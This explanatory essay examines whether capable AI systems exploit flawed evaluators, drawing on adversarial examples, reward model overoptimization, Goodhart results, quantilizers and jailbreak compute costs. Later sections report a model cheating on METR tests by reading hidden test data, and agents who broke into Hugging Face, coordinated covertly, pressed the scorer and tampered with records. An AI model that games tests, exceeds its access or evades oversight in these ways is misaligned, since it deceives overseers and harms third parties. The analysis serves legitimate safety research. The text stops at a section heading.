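The human judges decide the right label for an image that is far from any labeled example. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this labeling procedure lets attackers submit arbitrary images. But the procedure only works for tasks where people can easily agree on the answer, which made birds and bicycles a sensible choice. People might not agree so easily when judging the plans of a very capable AI system.

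The warm-up before the main contest used three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and one moved and rotated the image. Brown and colleagues expected people to find uninteresting ways to beat fixed attacks, and they supplied one themselves. It added random noise to each image and rounded the model's confidence to either 0 or 1. This stopped both pixel attacks by removing the signals they needed, but it made the model no better at recognizing birds, so the attacks' failure did not show that the model was robust.

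The warm-up was hard for ordinary models. In October 2018, the leaderboard on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, showed a Google Brain model with 98.8% accuracy on clean images but only 2.5% against one of the attacks. According to a copy of the page on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, Chongli Qin and colleagues claimed in April 2020 to have solved the warm-up, and the organizers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest.

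The launch seems never to have happened, and there is no sign that anyone won the defender's prize. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* listing dates the last change to the contest's code to September 2020. The organizers may have moved on, so this doesn't show that the task was impossible. But it took about a year and a half for anyone to claim success against three attacks known in advance, and the contest apparently never tested a defense against attackers who could submit whatever they liked.

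## The reply that a misaligned system's search has no perturbation budget

People who worry about misaligned AI can accept the 2018 critique and keep their worst-case arguments. Unlike the standard attacker, a system that optimizes against an evaluator has no given image and no ε. Let R be the set of outputs or plans that the system can reach, and S(a) the evaluator's score for an option a. The search looks for

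$$a^{*}=\underset{a\in R}{\arg\max}\;S(a)$$

An evaluator that is right about ordinary plans, and about small variations on them, could still be badly wrong about the plan a search ranks highest. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that even if a function that tells an AI system whether an action looks good is right about nearly all natural inputs, it isn't safe to let it "drive an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

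Adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make. A commenter on the essay saw this as a problem and asked whether, when the attacker is a superintelligence trying to optimize the universe, we "have to model it as being allowed to do anything."

"Anything" is too strong, because R depends on the system's abilities, its access and the time it has. A program that only sends text to a reviewer can send any text up to some length, but it can't open a valve. The reply needs a weaker claim, that R is far larger than what the developers tested and isn't limited to cases close to familiar ones. The reply also assumes that the system searches against its evaluator, which is a separate dispute.

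An unlimited search range would be harmless if the evaluator made no serious errors anywhere in that range. In a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reprints, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would have "weird squiggles", inputs outside the training data on which the network departs from what people meant. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if the network and its training set were large enough. The essay leans toward Christiano, mainly because attacks on the adversarially trained networks of Gaziv and colleagues also changed what people saw. But Christiano's guess was about perturbations of natural images, and the reply concerns inputs far from any natural image, so the reply could still hold even if he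 was right.

### The small ball supplied the right answers

Without a perturbation budget to keep changes small, researchers can't assume that an altered image keeps its original's label. A hundred rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produce five million altered images, each of which reuses the label of its original. Labeling them by hand at ten seconds each would take about 14,000 hours.

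The essay points out that, strictly speaking, no program can check whether something is an adversarial example. A program can look for inputs that raise the loss, but only people can judge whether such an input still matches its label. Researchers can skip this check when ε is small. To check an evaluator's score for an unfamiliar plan, a person has to work out what would happen if somebody carried it out.

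The same commenter doubted that people could fill the gap. Asking them about arbitrary situations is slow and expensive unless the system can learn from very few answers, and human judgment may also have adversarial examples. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that human vision has them.

The missing labels are also a problem for the reply. Robust accuracy measures a classifier's errors within the perturbation budget. No one can measure an evaluator's accuracy in the same way on everything a capable system could reach, so the claim that the evaluator's errors there are frequent or severe rests on less direct evidence.

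### Errors that 20 million random tests missed

In an artificial task, a formula can give the right answer for every input, so a program can count the errors even when an attacker moves far from the starting point. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a task like this. A network has to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres share a center and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They have 500 dimensions, but the right answer depends only on a point's distance from the center.

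They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent from a random point for up to 1,000 steps, keeping the point on its sphere so that its label stayed correct. The search found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average only 0.18 away from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

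A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can be so accurate and still have so many flaws. The boundary that it draws between the spheres is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^{2}=1$$

where the z's are the point's coordinates, after a rotation, and the α's are numbers that the network learns. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million random ones, although at least 325 of its 500 α's were outside that range. At a random point all the coordinates are small, so the α's that are too high and the α's that are too low roughly cancel out. A search can move to a point where one coordinate is large and its α is wrong, and there nothing cancels.

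The same network trained on 50 million points learned all 500 numbers correctly. It then made no errors on the spheres, so no search of any size could find one. The success was unusually complete because the network had exactly the right form for the problem.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

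$$d\;\approx\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making the model 10,000 times as accurate only doubles the distance.

The theorem depends on points being spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs and plans aren't distributed that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a warning about geometry and says it doesn't prove that robustness on real images is impossible. The experiment is still good evidence for one step of the reply, that a search can find errors far too rare for random testing to catch.

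### Choosing the best of many options

A search for high scores finds options that the evaluator overrates, but it also finds options that score well because they are good. We can use simple statistics to work out which effect is larger.

Suppose the score S is the option's true value V plus an error X:

$$S=V+X$$

Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system looks at 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.24 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6 on average.

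How much of this is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Value and error have equal variances here, so each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's expected true value is about 2.3, well below its score, but the winner is still better than about 99% of the options. A perfect evaluator would only have raised the expected value to 3.24. With the flawed evaluator, searching a million options raises it to about 3.4. In this model, more searching always raises the winner's expected true value, even though the search exploits the evaluator's errors every time.

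That changes if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

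If the system accepts only options that score above t, and t keeps rising, the accepted options end up no better on average than options picked at random. But if the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing as t rises.

Picking the best of n options differs slightly from setting a threshold, but the same thing happens. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. The true value is standard normal throughout.

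| Error | Best of 1,000: score | Best of 1,000: true value | Best of 1,000,000: score | Best of 1,000,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, variance 3 | about 14 | about 0.35 | about 140 | about 0.035 |

The last two rows have errors with the same variance, so the difference comes from the shape of the tails. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 140 most likely comes from one very large error, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the option is good. The score rises tenfold while the true value falls tenfold.

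Real reward models may be closer to the first two rows. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two of them, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those for one set of random text were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for text with extreme scores on one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output, but a language model would almost never write that text by itself. The researchers warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of value and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

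Even the heavy-tailed case isn't a disaster by itself. A true value of zero is the average for ordinary options, so the search has just wasted time. The search does harm only if the errors favor harmful options or a typical option is already harmful.

### Reward models pushed too far

Experiments on language models have found that true quality can rise at first and then fall as optimization continues, a pattern researchers call over-optimization. The simple model with normal errors rules this pattern out.

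Gao and colleagues studied reward model overoptimization in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and measured how the gold reward changed.

They measured optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of a system's outputs has moved from where it started. Its unit is the nat. For a system that writes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, they used the formula

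$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

with a natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs comes to about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence at the peak. After that, the formula implies that the optimized system is worse than the original. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but needed more divergence for both.

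Independent normal errors can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to outputs that are unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This is close to what the reply predicts, since the search leaves the region where the evaluator is reliable.

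More encouragingly, they also found that larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system automatically exploits its evaluator more. But they tested only those two sizes, and warned that their trends might break down once models could manipulate a reward model on purpose.

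*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ. They proved that no method can improve true quality by more than

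$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, extra optimization can't raise this ceiling, but it can still exploit errors. Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly, since doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

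Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and as many as 8,192 responses to choose from. The best gold reward each reward model could achieve grew roughly as the square root of log M. For their smallest model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this result can't distinguish between the two, though it does rule out much faster growth. They also note that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, can reduce over-optimization, citing work from as late as 2025.

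All of these experiments measured "true" quality by another model's ratings, and over-optimization produced worse answers. They show that strong search against a flawed evaluator can backfire, but they provide little evidence about how severe the harm could be.

### When a typical outcome is a disaster

Heavy-tailed errors bring the search back to the average option, so it matters which options are averaged. In the model by Kwa and colleagues, the average is over the system's ordinary behavior, which may be harmless. A capable agent that cares only about outcomes might instead choose from every outcome it could bring about.

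*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a humanoid robot. If a random, untrained network controls the robot, it will probably fall over and lie there, so it is safe because it is incompetent. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal as well as it can would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and most such arrangements would be terrible for people.

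They proved that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent stays above a chosen safety threshold V† only if its reward function r̂ contains a great deal of information about what people really want, r*:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\Big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the amount of information. On the right, p_att is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of how well things turn out for people when an agent optimizes a reward function that contains no information about their wishes. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the stated probabilities of heads. In complicated environments p_att is tiny, because hardly any particular outcome is achievable. The developers would therefore have to specify in advance which of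 a huge number of alternatives are safe.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the last term is 0.001, and p_att is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the reward function needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, since a comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, but it isn't an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for an AI that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the developers might need millions or billions of descriptions. The theorem doesn't determine which figures are realistic.

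The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People train reward models because this is false. For example, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups must still be independent. They have therefore described a mechanism that could turn an unlimited search into a catastrophe, but whether real evaluators are ignorant enough for it to work remains open.

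They also proved that, under a mild condition, optimizing some reward function by some limited amount is better than not optimizing at all, however little information developers can give about what people want. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

### Other ways to limit a search

A perturbation budget on a spammer is only an assumption, because the spammer isn't bound by it. AI developers are in a better position, because they can limit their own system's search, provided the system can't remove the limit. The limit doesn't have to be based on distance from a familiar input.

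The simplest limit on the search is the number of candidates. Suppose a system's ordinary output is dangerous with probability p. The highest-scoring of n outputs can be dangerous only if at least one of the n is, and the chance of that is at most np. If p is one in a billion, the top output of 1,000 is dangerous at most one time in a million, even if the evaluator scores dangerous outputs highest. The risk can therefore be very low even though the search could still select any output the system can write.

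A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the risk in much the same way. It ranks the system's ordinary actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action was to begin with. If P(a) is the ordinary probability of an action, its new probability Q(a) is at most P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

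With q at one in 1,000, the expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of ordinary behavior. This bound holds even if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed or favor harmful actions, and even if the evaluator is wrong about everything.

The guarantee also limits how useful the quantilizer is. It seldom finds a brilliant action that ordinary behavior would produce only once in a billion tries, for the same reason that it seldom finds a disastrous one. The risk also grows with repeated use. If a billion uses would ordinarily lead to one disaster, the bound allows as many as 1,000. The bound offers little protection if ordinary behavior is already dangerous, as it would be for a system waiting for a chance to act against its developers.

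Developers more often use a divergence penalty, which lowers the system's reward as its outputs move away from their original distribution. This is a weaker protection. Suppose training turns a one-in-a-billion behavior into something the system does 1% of the time, while leaving the relative frequency of everything else unchanged. The divergence is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}\;\approx\;0.15\text{ nats}$$

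Choosing the best of 1,000 uses about 5.9 nats of divergence, nearly 40 times as much, yet can raise the frequency of the same behavior to at most one in a million. The misaligned system's divergence is small because it behaves as before 99% of the time, but that doesn't make it safe if the remaining 1% is catastrophic. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward is heavy-tailed, some systems achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence by rarely producing an output with an enormous score. The theorem shows only that such systems exist, and the researchers think actual training would more likely increase both reward and divergence.

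Gao and colleagues likewise concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty on divergence worked about as well as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

Computing power is a limit too. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. Their main measure is the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests, and it doesn't include ε. Security engineers similarly rate a lock or a cipher by the work it takes to break.

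The computation an attack needs depends heavily on the method. Against the half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, a gradient-based attack needed about 20 trillion operations, and an attack using ready-made prompt templates needed about 8 trillion. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, the gradient-based attack needed twenty times as many operations, about 400 trillion, but the template attack needed only about three times as many, about 23 trillion.

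In one small model, extra safety training increased the compute needed for both attacks that rewrite prompts, but it made the gradient attack more effective. That attack had not reached 50% success within ten steps against the original model, and after the extra training it did so with 189 trillion operations.

Limits of this size might briefly discourage a person with one computer. The gradient attacks took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Training a large AI system already uses far more computing power, and that training may be the search that finds the evaluator's errors.

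How much a limit on computing power restricts a search also depends on how efficiently the search uses that power. On the spheres, following the gradient for at most 1,000 steps found errors that 20 million random tests had missed. The rating that Ehghaghi and colleagues give a model could drop if somebody invented an attack that needs less computing power, while the bound on picking from 1,000 ordinary outputs would stay the same.

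## Whether a capable optimizer behaves like an adversary

An AI system that is free to submit any plan may still never submit one that exploits its evaluator. The lack of a perturbation budget shows only how far a search could go, and possible exploits do no harm if nothing searches for them. In 2022 and 2023 several alignment researchers argued that a sensibly designed system wouldn't search for them. If they are right, people who compare such systems to attackers are wrong to assume that the systems are adversarial.

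### A planner and an agent with habits

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to shorten its waiting list for surgery. An evaluator predicts how much the manager would approve of each plan. The evaluator judges ordinary plans well but badly overrates a few, such as one that removes patients from the list on a technicality and is worded so skillfully that the manager is delighted.

If some plans fool the evaluator into rating them above every honest plan, a planner that ranks every reachable plan by predicted approval will choose one of them. Even if only one plan in a million does this, a planner that ranks a trillion plans will find about a million of them.

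Now suppose an agent uses the same evaluator but, like an experienced administrator, comes up with plans out of habit. It thinks of five, perhaps including a Saturday clinic or reminder calls to patients, and picks the one with the highest rating. If each plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a trick, the chance that the agent picks a trick is at most five in a million. The evaluator is equally flawed in both cases, but its worst errors rarely affect this agent because it almost never considers the plans that trigger them.

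No real system could rank every plan, because ten choices at each of 100 steps already make 10^100 plans. People who use the exhaustive planner in arguments treat it as an idealization that capable systems will approach. The objectors think it is the wrong idealization, because a real agent also has to decide what to think about next. An agent that wants good results has no reason to spend time inventing plans that would fool its own judgment.

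But if the agent's five plans get excellent results, something must already have selected them very strongly, so the dispute is then about how the agent acquired the habits that produce them.

Suppose training produced them by sampling plans and rewarding those the evaluator rated highly. If tricks make up a share p of the plans at the start and training samples N plans, the chance that it never meets a trick is

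$$(1-p)^{N}\approx e^{-Np}$$

If one sample in a million is a trick, training on five million samples has only about a 0.7% chance of finding none. Suppose each later round of training then doubles the odds that the agent suggests a trick. Twenty rounds would raise the odds from one in a million to about even. The agent would then often try to fool the manager, even though it still considers only five plans at a time.

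But if tricks start at one in a billion, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any will come up in the same training. The evaluator's errors are then nearly harmless, even though an exhaustive planner would still find them. So an evaluator for an agent with habits only has to be right about the plans that come up in training and use, which is much easier than being right about everything. But developers can't confirm this by checking the plans an untrained system suggests, because training changes which plans come up.

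Habits don't remove rare failures either, because an agent that makes enough decisions will probably come across a trick sooner or later.

### Wanting the result or wanting the rating

An agent's goal matters as much as the number of plans it considers. One agent might want patients to have their operations sooner, and another might want the manager to approve of its plans. They behave alike until one of them can fool the manager. A plan that fools the manager is a complete success for the agent that wants approval, but a mistake for the other agent because the patients are still waiting.

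An agent that wants shorter waits can still make mistakes, such as overestimating how much a Saturday clinic would help. But it has a reason to check its forecasts, whereas the agent that wants approval has a reason to look for more tricks.

The objectors concluded that developers should abandon any design in which the AI's purpose is to earn high ratings for its plans. They doubted that anyone could build a rater able to withstand a system of similar intelligence that was determined to fool it. Adding more raters, or making the rater smarter, would still leave the AI working against the part of the design meant to evaluate it.

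The objection does not apply to ratings that developers use only in training. A reward changes what a system is inclined to do, but the system doesn't have to end up wanting the reward, just as a child praised for reading may come to like books rather than the praise.

But developers also don't know how to make an AI want shorter waits. If they reward it whenever the waiting list gets shorter, it may learn to want a shorter list. It can then achieve its goal by removing patients from the list, without searching for errors in anyone's judgment. Careful reflection won't prevent this, because the agent would be checking its plans against the wrong goal.

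So both designs depend on how well the developers do their job. A rater may be good enough if the system can't find its remaining errors, and a goal may be good enough if it is only slightly wrong. The objectors think slight errors in a goal are much less dangerous than errors in a rater, since a single badly overrated plan can ruin an exhaustive search. That is a good argument against exhaustive planners, but a less convincing one when comparing two limited systems, because a capable agent can also pursue a slightly wrong goal to an extreme.

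If systems that pursue goals single-mindedly tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to choose less single-minded ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a machine built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without searching for a strange new way to do so. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and Grace thinks buyers of AI may feel the same.

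Grace admits that customers would probably still buy systems with more independence than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people. A machine with fixed responses is also less useful for new problems. People who pay for an AI to design a drug or prove a theorem want it to find approaches that nobody has thought of.

### Learning faces and maximizing them

In an older argument, Yudkowsky claims that human values are fragile, so an AI system whose goals were only slightly wrong could produce very bad results. If you wrote down everything people care about but forgot boredom, an AI that followed the list might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment.

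Grace replies that you could say the same about faces. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and a person writing out human values from memory might too. Systems that learn from many examples seem to make smaller errors. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits looked badly wrong to Grace, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She suggests that an AI that learned her values as well as it learns faces might carry them out better than she does.

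Defenders of the fragility argument have a short answer, which is to ask for the image that looks *most* like a face. Generating faces and searching for the highest score are different tasks:

$$x\sim p(x)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad x^{*}=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;F(x)$$

An image generator samples from a distribution it learned from photographs, so nearly everything it produces resembles a photograph. A search for the image that scores highest on a face detector considers all possible images. Nothing keeps that search near real photographs, so the highest-scoring image may not look like a normal face at all. A system can therefore be very good at producing typical faces without containing a measure of "facelikeness" that would stay accurate under a strong search.

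Grace's supporters respond that modern generators don't work by maximizing a detector's score. Earlier programs did something close to that and produced bizarre pictures, which is partly why researchers switched to other methods. Setting all of a modern face generator's random inputs to their average gives its most typical output, which is still an ordinary face.

Both sides are right about the systems they have in mind. The face analogy is reassuring about an AI that imitates good administrators, because its plans come from something like p. It is much less reassuring about an AI that has to find plans better than any in its examples, because something has to score those plans, and the scores have to stay accurate even as the AI searches for plans that score highly.

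A system that learns what people value also won't necessarily act on it. Grace acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. An AI model's ability to draw faces well isn't evidence against this possibility.

### Does anything in training fight back?

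The comparison with computer security also drew criticism in 2023. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers notice which ones get through, and soon the product may block almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that gives AI systems good values 99% of the time should work just as well the next time it is used.

The critics also doubted that intuitions from security apply to neural networks, which tolerate changes that would wreck a cipher. Researchers can often swap neighboring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or combine skills from separately trained copies by adding up their parameter changes. These results are a fair reason to be careful about borrowing intuitions from security. But image classifiers can cope with random noise and still fail against adversarial noise, so tolerance of arbitrary changes is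 weak evidence that a network will tolerate changes chosen to cause failure.

Their point about chatbots is stronger. Users write prompts meant to make chatbots break their rules, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation doesn't steer toward such prompts by itself. Similarly, enough hunger, exhaustion or pain would make almost anyone behave badly, but nobody concludes from this that everyone has bad values, and decent people try to avoid situations that would corrupt them. An AI system might also be safe with some adversarial examples left in it, if it recognizes the danger and avoids it.

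This depends on the system having decent values to protect. And a 99% success rate is less comfortable than it sounds. If each of 50 independent training runs has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

Developers copy one another's methods, so the runs may not be independent, and the failures could happen all together or not at all. One of those failures might be a system that does study its overseers. The critics accept that such a system would be an adversary, but they want developers to avoid creating it so that they never have to defend against it.

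### When training does the exploiting

Gradient descent can act like an adversary by finding an evaluator's errors, even though it has no intent and may be fairly unintelligent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* separates the main AI system from its helpers, which are other machine learning systems that developers use to train or check it. When a helper's output feeds into training, the process that produces the main system can exploit the helper even if the main system itself isn't trying to do anything.

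Such a process doesn't have to find the best option either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) studies when optimizing a substitute for the real goal can make behavior worse. It counts any search that moves through a series of candidates as optimization, such as stochastic gradient descent, even if the search doesn't reach a local optimum. The dispute over exhaustive planners therefore mostly doesn't affect this version of the search argument.

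*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives several examples of training that exploited an evaluator. Reward models for language models still give high scores to gibberish, even after being retrained on new outputs, so developers have to keep the language model close to its original behavior. Human judges approved of a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. A program that began with random parameters also learned to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time. It needed 6% to beat a hardened version of KataGo.

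A 2017 experiment cited in the same essay shows how training can satisfy a check without fixing the problem. Networks trained against small perturbations resisted the usual attacks in a tiny region around each image, but they remained highly vulnerable to adversarial examples copied from another network.

The pressure to exploit a helper depends on how developers use it. The essay describes its own ratings as subjective.

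| How developers use the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reward the main system, as a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| As part of training the main system to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As an imitation-trained model that solves hard problems by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
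| To audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The model that consults copies of itself has a reason to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, because a bad answer would only spoil its own work. Similarly, the agent that wants shorter waits has no use for a plan that fools it. The model would still be very capable of exploiting a copy because it knows its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to other copies.

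A company that has spent a fortune on a system is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. It will probably adjust the training and try again. If it does this often enough, the audit gradually becomes part of the training and loses the apparent safety of a test that nobody trains on.

The objection about habits and goals counts mainly against the version of the search argument in which the AI itself searches for plans that get high ratings. The version in which training does the searching needs a different answer, such as a better evaluator or less optimization pressure on it. The rare-failure argument doesn't depend on a search. The strategic argument requires an adversary, so evidence that training seldom produces hostile goals would weaken it, but that evidence wouldn't show that a system with hostile goals would behave harmlessly.

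### A model that cheated on its tests

By 2026 developers had evidence beyond toy examples of whether capable systems exploit their evaluators. Weaker systems were already known to do this. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the behavior specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving what people intended. They compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers without learning the material.

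In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI systems, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defined cheating as improving results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, the model obtained hidden information about the tests that would judge its work. In another, it accessed hidden code that described the expected answer.

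The cheating made a large difference to METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
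| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator that couldn't recognize cheating would have made the model look at least 24 times as capable as METR's usual rule did. The model's true capability may lie between the two estimates, because it might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR didn't regard any of the figures as reliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every recorded attempt at them.

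These tests give only limited evidence about the model's goals. METR believes the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A model may not recognize that a shortcut is forbidden, or may interpret an instruction to pass the tests as permission to pass them by any means. METR was also mainly measuring ability, and its count covers only the cheating it detected.

OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI acknowledged some cheating in its own documentation for the model, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* on the day of the model's limited release.

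The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable systems don't look beyond conventional solutions. They don't show whether the model deliberately searched for weaknesses in each test or had learned a habit of taking shortcuts. If training had rewarded the model for passing flawed tests, habit alone could produce the same behavior.

### The Hugging Face incident

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days.

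*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with records.

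The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, repeated OpenAI's simpler explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators' account fits the search argument more closely because in it the agents were working on the evaluator itself. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test.

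Several features of the case make it hard to generalize. The test asked the agents to attack computer systems, so it's a poor guide to what a scheduling assistant would do. A badly configured test can also leave open a route that its designers thought they had closed, and an agent that follows it may not understand that it is off limits. The 1,200 agents also aren't 1,200 independent observations, because once they could share messages, a trick that one of them discovered could spread to the rest.

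However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that at least one agent described another's activity as malicious and decided not to take part. This makes it harder to blame everything on ambiguous instructions. It also shows that agents in much the same position responded to the test differently, which we wouldn't expect if they were all simply relentless score maximizers.

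The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents, in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### Breaking the rules without a hostile goal

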